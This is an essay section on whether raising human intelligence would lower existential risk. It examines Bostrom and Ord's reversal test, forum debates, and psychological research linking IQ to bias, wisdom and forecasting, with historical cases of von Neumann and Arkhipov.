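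The link between IQ and mortality is very indirect evidence that more intelligence would make humanity safer. The correlation is small, and a person forgetting to take her tablets differs in many ways from an organisation misreading a missile warning. More intelligent people would probably also attempt more dangerous things. If a hundred laboratories each have a 0.1% chance of a disastrous leak each year, the chance of at least one leak is about 9.5% a year. If cleverer staff halve the risk at each laboratory but a cleverer society runs three hundred of them, the chance rises to about 14%. The staff would have to cut the risk at each laboratory to a third of its original level to keep the total risk unchanged.

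### One per cent of ten million scientists

Much of the hoped-for benefit would come from gains too small for any one person to notice. In *Three Ways to Advance Science*, a short piece for *Nature*'s podcast, Bostrom (2008) imagines a cheap and completely safe drug that improves all-round cognitive performance by 1%. He estimates that if the world's 10 million scientists all benefited from it, science would speed up by roughly as much as if 100,000 new scientists had joined them, which is more than even an Einstein or a Darwin could contribute directly. *3 Ways to Advance Science* (2012), a version of the text from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, changes "roughly" to "at least" and adds that the effect would probably be much greater.

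The estimate of 100,000 extra scientists is a thought experiment. It is 1% of 10 million, on the assumption that a scientist who thinks 1% better produces 1% more science. The drug would be equivalent to about 200,000 extra scientists if output grew with the square of performance, but far fewer than 100,000 if most scientists are waiting for grants, equipment or slow experiments. The 1% also doesn't correspond to any particular number of IQ points.

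In *Superintelligence* (2009), a brief answer to a question from the website Edge rather than his later book of that name, Bostrom says that human brain power is arguably the "chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation. The closer this is to being true, the more the drug would achieve, but the claim is about how fast civilisation develops, not how safe it is. Slate repeats Bostrom's estimate and says that faster science could improve the response to asteroids, supervolcanoes and infectious diseases, but could also give many people access to a doomsday weapon sooner.

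Sandberg made a similar calculation for the whole population, not just scientists. He guessed that if everyone became 1% smarter, daily life would hardly change, but the economy might grow by a few per cent, technology would develop slightly faster and government would improve. Most of these benefits would go to people other than the one who took the drug, through her taxes, her ideas and the mistakes she no longer made. He offered this as an answer to the common complaint that enhancement would simply help the rich get richer.

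He pointed out that it also creates a free-rider problem. Suppose each user loses 10 by taking the drug, counting side effects, and gains 6, while the rest of society gains 30. Each person does best if everyone else takes it and she doesn't. If everyone reasons this way, nobody takes it, although each person would be 26 better off if everyone did. Governments subsidise vaccines and schools partly for this reason, and the same reasoning would justify subsidising augmentation.

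The subsidy makes sense only if the effects on other people are good overall. A cleverer fraudster can do other people more harm. And if the weapons designers of two rival countries all become 1% smarter, neither country is safer.

### The average and the extremes

Raising a population's average IQ could help because ordinary voters, nurses, reactor operators and officials would make better decisions. Having more exceptionally intelligent people could also help, because some research problems can only be solved by one very good idea. These two effects are easy to confuse, because a small rise in the average greatly increases the number of people with very high IQs.

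If scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean *m* and a standard deviation of 15, the share of people who score above a threshold *t* is

1 − Φ((*t* − *m*) / 15)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations above its mean. With a mean of 100, a score of 145 is 3 standard deviations above it, and 0.135% of people score higher. If everyone gains 5 points, 145 is only 2.67 standard deviations above the new mean, and the share rises to 0.383%, or about 2.8 times as many people. If everyone gains 15 points, the share is 2.28%, about 17 times as many. The last row of the table shows a different policy, in which one person in a hundred, chosen regardless of IQ, gains 30 points and nobody else gains anything.

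| Change | Rise in the average | Share above 130 | Share above 145 | Share above 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.28% | 0.135% | 0.003% |
| Everyone gains 5 points | 5 | 4.78% | 0.383% | 0.012% |
| Everyone gains 15 points | 15 | 15.9% | 2.28% | 0.135% |
| 1% of people gain 30 points | 0.3 | 2.75% | 0.292% | 0.026% |

Strong augmentation for 1% of people would raise the average IQ by only 0.3 points, which would barely improve the quality of voters. Yet it would produce about twice as many people with IQs above 160 as a gain of 5 points for everyone. The choice of programme should therefore depend on whether the goal is better elections or better physics.

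These figures assume that the bell curve holds far from the average, where test publishers have little data, and that points gained through augmentation represent as much real ability as points people have now. The rows in which everyone gains also assume that everyone gains equally. If everyone who now scores below 100 gained 10 points, the average would still rise by 5, but the share above 145 would not change.

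Estimates of how many people worldwide have very high IQs are much less certain. In the discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a reader estimated that about 11 million people have IQs above 145, assuming a worldwide average of 100. Another participant objected that test publishers set that average in the richest and healthiest countries. If the worldwide average is 90, which is a rough guess, the number falls to about one million.

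The reader's more important point was that almost none of those millions of people work on the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival, so the ability to see which problems matter most may have little to do with IQ. The reply was that this ability requires high intelligence together with other, unidentified traits, and that extra IQ is a poor substitute for them. This is a guess, but if it is right, raising everyone's IQ would still multiply the number of people with the ability. In a country of 100 million where one person in a thousand has the other traits, regardless of IQ, about 135 people have them and also score above 145. If augmentation raised everyone's IQ by 5 points without affecting the other traits, about 383 would.

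In his estimate, Bostrom adds up the work of individual scientists, so 100,000 average scientists outweigh one Einstein. This is hard to reconcile with the hope for exceptional people, because those who want more Einsteins usually believe that no number of average scientists could replace one.

### Strengthening the majority

Raising everyone's IQ would also multiply the number of highly intelligent people who want to do harm. If one person in 100,000 at every IQ level wanted to cause mass death, a country of 100 million would now have one or two such people with IQs above 145. It would have about four if everyone gained 5 points and about 23 if everyone gained 15.

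tsvibt's answer is that everyone else would be cleverer too. Societies usually restrain the few people who break strong moral rules because most people object to what they do. A powerful technology that only a few people have can upset this arrangement, since a dangerous minority might capture it, or its owners might drift away from everybody else's morals. If augmentation were widely available, the majority would also become better at spotting and stopping dangerous behaviour, and perhaps at judging what is moral in the first place.

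But equal access doesn't change the balance. If ninety-nine people restrain one, and all hundred become twice as effective, the odds are still ninety-nine to one. The majority's advantage grows only if intelligence helps enforcement more than evasion. *HIA and X-risk part 2* gives reasons to fear the opposite, at least for AI research, because regulation may depend less on new ideas than the research does. It compares the danger to tax evasion and media piracy, which authorities have never eliminated. A majority can also lose to a single person if one success is enough to cause a catastrophe.

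The argument also fails if augmentation reaches the rich first. A reader of *New cause area*, a post proposing that donors fund human intelligence amplification, commented that the technology should be available by default to everyone, whatever their class or country. New medical technologies are rarely available to everyone at first. Until access became widespread, the better-off would be the powerful minority that tsvibt warns about.

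### Less reason to gamble

People who want to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that could do almost any intellectual work a person can), usually promise cures for diseases, longer lives, and cheap energy and housing. tsvibt argues that if millions of brilliant people were already supplying these things, there would be less reason to risk building AGI, and the risk would be harder to defend in public. *FAQ*, a collection of replies to objections, suggests that visibly fast progress on augmenting human intelligence might weaken the motive to build AGI even before augmentation delivered anything.

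The logic is sound for someone who weighs the gamble calmly. If life without the technology is worth 50, success is worth 100 and disaster is worth 0, the gamble is worth taking when the chance of success is above 50%. If augmentation raises the value of life without the technology to 80, the chance of success has to be above 80%.

tsvibt also expects abundance to make people behave better. A society with resources to spare can afford to care about the distant future, monitor dangerous research and negotiate treaties. He cites the centuries-long trend towards less war, more generous welfare and more liberty, which he thinks growing wealth may explain. He suspects, too, that some clever children end up building dangerous AI partly because school stifled them, other children bullied them and they had few peers. He says this could be true of 4% or 40% of such people, and calls much of it speculation.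 If he is right, a richer society with many more very clever children would treat them better and lose fewer of them to projects of that kind.

But the same centuries of growing wealth also produced nuclear weapons, and some of the world's richest companies are leading the race to build AGI. Many of the people trying to build it want to because they think they can, or because they expect it to be cheaper than human experts and to work without sleep. More human talent would not remove those motives. It would do even less to reassure a government that fears its rival will build AGI first, since a country that cures cancer can still be just as afraid of falling behind.

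## The reversal test and the objections to it

The case for augmentation weighs particular good effects of intelligence against particular bad ones, and nobody can be sure of having listed them all. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) looked for a way to make progress without a complete list. They were concerned with all the consequences of enhancement, not only existential risk, and wondered why so many people expected a safe and affordable method of raising intelligence to make the world worse.

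Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suspected that some opposition to raising human intelligence comes from status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They cite a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Researchers asked both groups to choose among the same six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of the customers with the more reliable supply chose to keep it, and under 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58% chose to keep their less reliable service, and under 6% chose the more reliable, more expensive one.

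The reversal test is a way to detect the same bias in opinions about enhancement. If someone thinks that raising a trait would have bad consequences overall, the test is to ask her whether lowering it would have good ones. If she thinks that would be bad too, she is claiming that the present level is a local optimum, a point from which a small step either way makes things worse. Few levels of any trait are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were. She therefore needs to explain why it is, and if she can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

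People can pass the test. Bostrom and Ord say that making everyone four inches taller might well do no net good, because clothes, buildings and vehicles fit people's current height. The philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement, may pass it differently. He seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they have now, so he isn't claiming that the present amount is ideal.

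### Poison in the water

A critic could object that change itself has drawbacks, in either direction. Bostrom and Ord devised a second version, the double reversal test, partly to answer this objection.

A chemical gets into the water supply. Nobody can remove it, there is no other source of water, and it will cause mild brain damage that lowers everyone's intelligence. Scientists have developed a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. Almost everyone would want people to have the therapy.

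Many years later the chemical begins to disappear. The therapy still works, so if nobody does anything, people will gradually become more intelligent than they were before the accident. If the chemical cost them 5 IQ points and the therapy gave them 5, the average will rise from 100 to 105. Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd for the government to add fresh poison to keep the average at 100. But leaving the water alone has the same result as giving the therapy to people who were never poisoned. Someone who accepts leaving the water alone seems to have no good reason, as far as consequences go, to reject giving the therapy.

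The story separates two meanings of "status quo", the present level of intelligence and whatever happens if nobody intervenes. These usually coincide, but in the second half of the story they differ. The story also addresses transition costs, since society would have to adapt its schools and tax codes to cleverer people whether the gain came from a clinic or from cleaner water.

The story is less convincing about existential risk. Most people would refuse to poison the water for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as the harm to people's health and quality of life. Someone could refuse for those reasons and still believe that the rise to 105 would make a catastrophe slightly more likely. The recovery is also gradual and reaches everyone, whereas a new therapy might reach one country or one profession first.

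### The argument in three steps

tsvibt applies the simple test directly to existential risk, with the warning that the result is "not actually a proof":

1. Making many people less intelligent would not lower existential risk.
2. The present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one for keeping the risk low.
3. So making people more intelligent would probably lower the risk.

Roko had made the same argument in the 2009 online exchange. One participant thought that more intelligent people would mean more danger, and Roko replied that this person presumably did not believe putting lead in the water supply would reduce existential risk.

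Lead is a vivid example, but not a very good one. As somebody pointed out at the time, believing that lead would lower the risk is different from recommending it. Lead also damages the kidneys, and researchers link it to impulsive behaviour, so anyone who imagines a population exposed to lead is imagining more than a drop in IQ. A cleaner question is whether the world would be safer if everyone's IQ dropped by 5 points overnight and nothing else about them changed.

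In Step 1, the share of people with IQs above 145 would fall by about two-thirds, so the most difficult research would probably slow down a lot. Research into how to build AGI would slow down, and *HIA and X-risk part 2* assumes that all such research is bad because it brings AGI closer. Research on vaccines and alignment would slow down too. The existing nuclear warheads would remain, with slightly less able people looking after them. Step 1 therefore looks safer for dangers nobody has invented yet than for dangers that already exist.

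Another participant in 2009 called the question rather academic, because any realistic policy would make some groups smarter than others, and the effect on risk would depend on which groups. Few people would feel less safe if the staff of a secret bioweapons laboratory became slightly less intelligent, but many would if this happened to the officers who interpret missile warnings. Step 1 is a claim about the net effect across all such groups, which nobody has worked out.

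### Risk per year and total risk

A commenter called wuwei answered Roko's challenge by suggesting that if nobody had an IQ above 100, life would be worse but existential risk would be drastically lower. This is a much bigger change than a little lead would cause, since it removes the upper half of the distribution. Wuwei then remembered nuclear and biological weapons and partly withdrew the claim, but added that quite intelligent, well-intentioned people had created most of these threats.

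Another commenter, steven0461, replied that such a population might well face less risk per year for a while, but would probably never find a way to escape existential risk permanently, so its total risk over all time would approach 100%.

Some invented figures show how both could be right. Suppose the less intelligent population faces a 2% risk of extinction every century forever. The present population faces a risk of one in six per century, but if it survives three centuries, it finds a way to end the risk permanently.

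| Centuries from now | Chance that the duller population survives | Chance that the present population survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 83% |
| 10 | 82% | 58% |
| 27 | 58% | 58% |
| 100 | 13% | 58% |

For the first 27 centuries, the less intelligent population is more likely than the present one to be alive, and after that it is less likely. Two people could therefore agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about step 1. Someone who cares mostly about her grandchildren should prefer the less intelligent population, while someone who cares equally about everyone who might ever live should prefer the present one.

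steven0461's reply depends on there being an escape to find. If the present population went on facing a one-in-six risk for ever, its chance of survival would also approach zero, and much faster. The duller population might not stay dull for ever, either. It could spend a few quiet centuries at 2% and then recover, although it would presumably make poorer use of the time.

The time horizon matters even for people who worry only about AI. *HIA and X-risk part 2* assigns substantial probability both to AGI arriving within ten years and to its not arriving for many decades. If AGI is ten years away, slowing research might keep everyone alive for longer. If it is many decades away, it matters more whether somebody solves alignment in the meantime. Step 1 could therefore be false over the next decade but true over the next century.

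### Why the present level might be best

Step 2 treats the present level of intelligence as if it had no special connection with safety. Opponents can reply that it has one.

The most obvious reason to think human intelligence is already at the best level is that evolution shaped it. If a different heart size had suited human bodies better, for example, people would probably have it by now. Bostrom and Ord argue that this reasoning does not carry over to intelligence. A bigger brain used to require more food when food was scarce and make birth more dangerous, but both problems are now much smaller. Evolution also selects for leaving descendants, which is not the same as making life go well. Their reply seems even stronger for existential risk, because our Stone Age ancestors never had to make decisions about technology as dangerous as missiles.

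Institutions are a more serious candidate for explaining why the present level of intelligence might be best, because people design them around the abilities they know. A bank's checks are hard enough to stop most of today's fraudsters but easy enough for today's clerks to carry out. Laboratories write their safety rules for a certain kind of technician. If everyone gained 15 IQ points, the clerks would make fewer mistakes, but the fraudsters would get round more of the checks.

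This meets the challenge, but perhaps only for a while. Banks can redesign their checks, and they would have cleverer people to do it. Once they had caught up, the old level of intelligence would no longer be best. So the argument from adaptation is largely about the problems of the transition.

Bostrom and Ord accept that such costs can justify leaving things alone. They note that few people doubt the metric system is better, but it is still unclear whether the United States should switch to it. They think people exaggerate the costs of enhancement, since schools already rewrite their curricula for trivial reasons. They also argue that society would bear the costs only once, while the benefits would be permanent.

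That answer is good for curricula but weaker for extinction, because a catastrophe during the transition would also be permanent. If augmentation would cut the risk of extinction from one in six per century to one in ten, but the transition adds a one-off risk, then augmentation improves the chance of surviving the next century only if the one-off risk is below about 7%. Over five centuries, the limit rises to about 32%. Nobody has estimated the one-off risk. *HIA and X-risk part 2* describes two ways it might arise. Many activities could speed up together and strain some system until it collapses, or those that adapt fastest could gain an advantage over the rest. For example, smugglers can change their route in a week, while a treaty takes years.

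A third reply is that whether a trait is safe can depend on other traits, so more intelligence without more patience or caution would be dangerous, as an adult's strength would be in a small child. The reversal test partly answers this, because the critic has to explain why intelligence and caution are in balance now. Evolution might have balanced them when people had only spears, but that balance is unlikely to be right now that people have nuclear weapons.

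The critic could answer that humanity's power has already outgrown its wisdom, as Sagan and others believed. If so, and if intelligence adds mostly to power, then a little less intelligence would make the world safer. This view is uncomfortable but consistent, and the reversal test does not refute it.

### Small steps and large ones

Someone objected in 2009 that Roko assumed that risk always moves in one direction as IQ rises. Roko replied that the test requires this only near the current average of 100.

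This is correct. On a graph of existential risk against average IQ, if the line slopes downwards at 100, a small fall in IQ raises the risk and a small rise lowers it, whatever the line's shape further away. Both small changes can raise the risk only if 100 is at the bottom of a dip, which is the coincidence described as unlikely in step 2.

But the same point limits what follows. Suppose the risk per century, in per cent, were

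*R*(*x*) = 17 − 0.2*x* + 0.01*x*²

where *x* is the number of IQ points that everyone has gained. The formula is made up, and nobody knows the real one. At present *x* is 0 and the risk is 17%. If everyone lost 5 points, it would rise to 18.25%, and if everyone gained 5 points, it would fall to 16.25%. So all three of tsvibt's steps hold for small changes. The risk is lowest, at 16%, after a gain of 10 points, and by 20 points it is back where it started. A gain of 30 points, which is where strong augmentation begins, would raise it to 20%.

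Conversely, small gains in intelligence might be dangerous and large ones safe. One participant in 2009 thought that above some level of intelligence everyone would be too clever to do anything globally disastrous with dangerous technology, and that the difficulty would be getting there "without mishap".

Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote that the test is less conclusive about very large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. In another footnote, they suggest extending the test to such changes by imagining a series of poisonings, each followed by a therapy that cancels the damage and then by a recovery. By the end, people would be far more intelligent than they are today. Bostrom and Ord ask at which point anyone should have refused the therapy or kept the poison.

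With the formula above and steps of 5 points, the answer is the third poisoning if existential risk is all that matters. But the third would look just like the first two to the people living through it. Our intuitions about the first step come from some familiarity with people as they are, and we have none with a society whose average member would score 145 today.

Even a 5-point rise in average IQ may have more than a small effect on dangerous research, because it would add many of the exceptionally able people who are most likely to invent something new.

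Bostrom and Ord are more hopeful about large gains. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, the small-brained relatives of early humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or humour, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that our uncertainty about what greater intelligence would bring is a reason in favour of it. But the tribe could not have foreseen the hydrogen bomb either, and it was in no danger of destroying itself. *Australopithecus* still went extinct, however, despite its low risk of self-destruction.

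### Who has to explain what

The reversal test shifts the burden of explanation to anyone who thinks that either raising or lowering intelligence would increase the danger. That is worth doing because many people probably think so without having asked themselves why. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked a way to meet this burden, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognise.

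The reversal test is also better at exposing status quo bias than bias in favour of the new. Bostrom and Ord mention that opponents could accuse enthusiasts of the second bias, but an enthusiast who wanted more intelligence whatever the present level was would pass the test every time.

The reversal test also cannot establish whether greater intelligence makes a population safer or less safe. It does not refute wuwei's original claim that a less intelligent population would be safer, because wuwei never claimed that the present level was best. Answering wuwei requires evidence about what more intelligent people do.

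## Whether cleverer people are wiser

Suppose a woman's IQ rises from 100 to 130 overnight but nothing else about her changes, including her memories, temper, friends and habit of trusting her first impression. How much does her judgement improve?

Nobody has run this experiment, because no known method raises an adult's IQ by anything like 30 points. Psychologists instead compare people who already differ in intelligence and check whether the more intelligent ones also judge better. These correlations may overstate what the woman would gain. Clever children tend to read more and stay at school longer, which may improve their judgement, and she would get none of that overnight. But the correlations may also understate her gain. Many of the studies use university students, who differ less in intelligence than the public does, and short tests with a lot of random error, and both shrink a correlation.

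As a rough guide, if a correlation of *r* between intelligence and judgement were entirely causal, raising intelligence by *k* standard deviations would raise judgement by *r* × *k* standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.3, someone of average intelligence and judgement who gained 30 IQ points (two standard deviations) would improve in judgement by 0.6 standard deviations. She would then have a higher IQ than about 98 people in 100 and better judgement than about 73.

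### Knowing when to think

If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents. Many people say 10 cents, which would make the total $1.20. Most people who get this wrong could easily do the sum, but they gave the first answer that came to mind and didn't notice that it needed checking.

In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, Stanovich and West (2008) looked at many such errors. Their seven studies compared students with higher and lower scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test that correlates strongly with IQ. The higher scorers were just as prone to many of the best-known biases. Their estimates shifted towards irrelevant numbers, they kept spending on something because they had already spent money on it, and they judged decisions by their outcomes.

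In a further experiment, ability did help students avoid some errors. Suppose, for example, that a die has four green faces and two red ones, and you have to predict 60 rolls. Many people say "green" about two-thirds of the time, to match the die, and get about 33 right. Saying "green" every time gets about 40 right, and more able students were more likely to see this. They were also better at rejecting a bad argument with a true conclusion, such as "All living things need water; roses need water; so roses are living things."

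Stanovich and West's explanation is that to avoid a bias, a person has to know the relevant rule, notice that her first answer might be wrong, and hold that answer back while she works out a better one. Intelligence helps most with working out the better answer. A student can see that the die task and the rose argument are puzzles, but many other biases arise in situations where she has no sign that her first answer might be wrong.

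Whether intelligence helps people avoid a bias can depend on whether the experiment's design alerts them to it. Suppose a disease threatens 600 people, and a health official must choose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble. People tend to prefer the certain programme if they read that it will save 200 people, and the gamble if they read that 400 will die under the certain programme, although these are the same outcome. When each student reads only one description, intelligence makes little difference. When the same student reads both, more intelligent students are more likely to notice that the descriptions match. *What intelligence tests miss*, a British Psychological Society article presenting the work of Stanovich's group, describes framing, anchoring and similar effects as "quite independent of intelligence", but limits this claim to experiments in which each person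 sees only one version.

This matters for dangerous technology because decision-makers usually see a choice described in only one way. A president, for example, would normally see a war plan described in terms of either lives saved or deaths, not both. But a government can have someone write the second version, and its cleverer members would then be more useful.

Rationality and intelligence are related. In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, Burgoyne and colleagues (2021) gave 331 people several tests of each and used a statistical method that removes much of the random error in single tests. The two correlated at 0.54, which is strong by the standards of psychology. However, some of the rationality tests did not reflect an ability shared with the other tests, so the result covers only part of what people mean by "rationality".

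### Noticing one's own bias

Stanovich and West also told American students about a car that was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78% of the students who were told the car was German said the United States should ban it, but only about 51% of those who were told it was American, a Ford Explorer, said Germany should ban it.

Psychologists call this myside bias, the habit of judging evidence and arguments by whether they suit one's own side. It is sometimes defensible. A doctor who reads that smoking is harmless should doubt the article, because she has good reason to believe the opposite. That defence is weak in the car example, since the students saw the same statistic in both cases and only the nationality changed.

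More intelligent students showed as much myside bias as the others. Stanovich's group also tested opinions on public policy, such as whether the invasion of Iraq had made Americans safer from terrorists. On 15 policy positions where the students showed the bias, it was never smaller among those of higher ability. These were all university students, so the two groups did not differ very much in ability. But if higher intelligence reduced the bias much, some sign of it should have appeared across the 15 positions. *Against the smarts fetish*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that someone can be extremely smart and still be dogmatic about her pet ideas.

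In a related, widely publicized study in 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich described several biases to 482 undergraduates and asked how prone they were to each one, and how prone other students were. Most people think they are less biased than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. The more intelligent students had slightly larger blind spots.

The clever students' greater confidence that they were less biased than their classmates had little basis. It would have been justified if intelligence protected people from bias, and West and his colleagues checked whether it did by giving students the bias tasks. Ability generally did not predict how well they did, and neither did the size of the blind spot.

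In *The New Yorker*, Jonah Lehrer reported the study under the headline "Why Smart People Are Stupid" and claimed that intelligence makes people more biased. A LessWrong post, *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, points out that West and his colleagues write twice that most biases in the wider literature become weaker with ability. The blind spot was an exception, and a worrying one, because a person who is sure she has no bias will see no reason to ask for a second opinion.

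### Reasoning towards a chosen conclusion

Failing to notice a bias is different from using one's intelligence to defend it. The best-known evidence that people do the latter comes from *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, by Dan Kahan and three colleagues. They showed about 1,100 American adults a table of invented results, which concerned a skin cream in one version and a ban on carrying concealed handguns in another.

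*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example with the same kind of numbers. Crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75. It rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Most people compare 223 with 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime. But crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without it, so the figures favour gun control.

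When the table was about skin cream, people who were good with numbers did much better than the rest. When it was about guns, they did well mainly if the right answer suited their politics. Liberals and conservatives who were good with numbers disagreed more about the gun table than those who were not, the opposite of what we would expect if poor arithmetic caused the disagreement. People whose politics fitted the right answer were more likely to find it, by 25 percentage points among the less numerate and 45 among the more numerate. Kahan and his colleagues think numerate people checked the figures carefully only when the quick answer was unwelcome.

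This result has not held up well. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a philosophy paper, lists four other groups that looked for the effect between 2020 and 2022 and did not find it. If the result were reliable, it would be the most damaging one for augmentation, since it would mean that more ability makes political disputes worse.

The most thorough attempt is *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023), which used a large random sample of Americans and five contentious issues instead of one. People read a table more accurately when its result suited their politics, but more numerate people were more accurate whether it suited them or not.

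These two findings are compatible. For example, less numerate people might find the right answer 50% of the time when it suits them and 40% when it doesn't, while more numerate people manage 70% and 60%. The more numerate group gets more answers right but is still 10 points worse at reading unwelcome tables than welcome ones. A society of such people would have better informed arguments, but with much the same bias.

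Research on climate change has had similar results. In the first experiment of *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, more numerate people were better at telling apart the results of two invented studies. The data were too weak to show whether they were less inclined to favour their own opinion. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook found very little motivated reasoning across a range of disputed scientific topics. People who reasoned better were more likely to accept what scientists say.

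There is now little reason to think that greater intelligence makes people more partisan on average. It may still do so for some people. A clever advocate for a bad cause can also persuade thousands of others, an effect that experiments testing people one at a time would not detect.

### Wise reasoning

Tests of bias detect errors in fairly simple problems. Wisdom matters most in problems with missing information and conflicting interests, and studies of such problems are smaller and harder to interpret.

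In *How to measure wisdom*, Judith Glück and her colleagues gave 170 adults four wisdom tests and two short intelligence tests. Three of the wisdom tests are questionnaires in which people describe themselves. In the fourth, people think aloud about a difficult life problem and trained raters score what they say. Scores on a test of inductive reasoning, which is close to what IQ tests measure, had correlations of −0.15 to 0.22 with the four wisdom tests. Vocabulary scores had similarly weak correlations, of 0.12 to 0.18. Openness to experience, a personality trait, correlated more strongly, at 0.37 to 0.59.

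Part of that difference comes from the method, since people who describe themselves as open will probably describe themselves as wise too. But openness also correlated more strongly than reasoning with scores on the test that raters marked, at 0.37 against 0.10. Other psychologists give somewhat higher figures for intelligence. *How Wisdom Emerges from Intellectual Development* puts the usual correlation between the abilities studied by intelligence researchers and those studied by wisdom researchers at about 0.3.

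For *Social class and wise reasoning about interpersonal conflicts*, Justin Brienza and Igor Grossmann asked roughly 200 adults to reason about conflicts between people. Those with more general knowledge and a larger vocabulary, which psychologists call crystallised ability, reasoned more wisely. Skill at unfamiliar puzzles, called fluid ability, showed no clear effect. Among people equal in both abilities, those with less education reasoned more wisely. Brienza and Grossmann suggest that people with less money and security depend more on others and so have more practice at seeing a quarrel from the other side.

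If so, much of wisdom comes from practice. The woman with 30 extra IQ points would wake up better at puzzles, but she would know no more about other people than she had the day before. She might learn faster from then on, and in ten years she could become much wiser, depending on whether she kept getting into situations that taught her something. Very able people may miss some of those situations, because they can often arrange their lives so that they seldom have to give way to anybody.

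How wisely people reason also depends on things that have nothing to do with IQ. In 2014 Grossmann and Ethan Kross asked people to imagine that either their own partner or a friend's had been unfaithful. People reasoned more wisely about the friend's situation than about their own. The difference disappeared when they thought about their own case from a distance, as an outsider would.

### Forecasting

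Scores on all these tests depend on what psychologists regard as wise or rational, whereas forecasts can be checked against what happens. Forecasting skill is only one part of wisdom, since a good forecaster may have terrible aims, but it is the part that matters most when people cannot learn by trial and error.

From 2011, American intelligence agencies paid for a tournament in which volunteers forecast world events. Barbara Mellers and her colleagues reported in 2015 on 743 of them, who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events in two years. Accuracy correlated at about 0.23 with scores on an inductive reasoning test, about as strongly with knowledge of politics, and at about 0.5 with how often people revised their forecasts. An open-minded attitude, working in a team and a short training course in probability also helped a little.

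The volunteers were cleverer than average, so the tournament's results probably understate how much intelligence matters in the whole population. But according to Philip Tetlock, who ran the project with Mellers, the top 2% or so, called superforecasters, scored higher on intelligence tests than about 80% of the public. The other volunteers scored higher than about 70%. On a bell curve, those figures correspond to IQs of about 113 and 108. A five-point gap cannot explain much of the large difference in accuracy between the two groups.

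If each correlation is wholly causal, the rule for converting correlations gives the following estimates for someone of average judgement who gains 30 IQ points.

| What the test measures | Correlation with intelligence | People in 100 she would now outperform |
|---|---|---|
| Wise thinking aloud, scored by raters | 0.10 | 58 |
| Accuracy in forecasting world events | 0.23 | 68 |
| Wisdom, usual figure | 0.3 | 73 |
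| Rationality, after removing random error | 0.54 | 86 |

None of the figures is negative, which counts against the fear that cleverer people would have worse judgement. A strong augmentation programme that moved most people from the 50th percentile of judgement to somewhere between the 58th and the 86th would be worth having if that were its only effect, but it would also increase their capability by a larger amount.

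### Von Neumann and Arkhipov

People who doubt that intelligence brings wisdom often mention John von Neumann. Colleagues who had also worked with several Nobel laureates thought he had the quickest mind they had met. He helped to design the atomic bomb and to found game theory. Around 1950 he wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union before it could build up a nuclear arsenal. His remark "If you say today at five o'clock, I say why not one o'clock?" is quoted in *Life* magazine's obituary.

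The quotation appeared in 1957, after his death and about seven years after he supposedly said it, so the wording may not be exact. But historians don't doubt that he favoured preventive war for a time.

Von Neumann reasoned that if war with the Soviet Union was coming anyway, it would be far worse later. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in August 1949, and in 1950 it had perhaps five, while the United States had about 300. To use invented figures, if attacking at once would have killed 10 million people and a later war would have killed 100 million, attacking would have saved lives on average as long as the chance of a later war was above 10%. Von Neumann seems to have thought that war was nearly certain.

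Everything therefore depended on a probability that nobody could calculate, and his brilliance at mathematics didn't help. His past may have influenced his estimate more. As a boy he had left Hungary with his family during the communist regime of 1919, and he later told American senators that he was violently anti-communist. He may have been using his intellect to defend a conclusion he had already reached, or he may have made an honest estimate that turned out badly. The absence of a war since then doesn't prove that the estimate was foolish, because even a likely war might not have happened.

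Von Neumann was not the only brilliant man to favour threatening or attacking the Soviet Union. Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, suggested after 1945 that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. Harry Truman, who had no university degree, told Americans in September 1950 that they did not believe in preventive war. By 1955 von Neumann was recommending patience and a long series of small decisions. His IQ had presumably not changed in those five years, but the Soviet arsenal had grown, and an attack would have led to far greater losses.

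The example of Vasili Arkhipov, who was aboard the submarine B-59 in October 1962, can't show that wisdom exists without high intelligence, although people often present him as von Neumann's opposite. Nobody knows how intelligent Arkhipov was, and a man who rose to command a submarine flotilla's staff was probably well above average.

The story is also less certain than popular versions make it sound. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, is the main source for the account in which the captain orders his men to prepare the torpedo and Arkhipov talks him out of it. This account became widely known only in 2002. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group, doubted that the captain ever seriously meant to fire. Arkhipov himself had described the incident in 1997, but he said the greatest danger came just after the submarine surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over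 it and fired their guns nearby. The captain could easily have mistaken this for an attack.

If Orlov's account is right, Arkhipov had at least two advantages besides good judgement. He was senior enough that the captain had to listen to him. He had also been second in command of the submarine K-19 the year before, when its reactor lost its coolant and radiation killed several of the crew within weeks. The other officers knew he could handle a disaster at sea.

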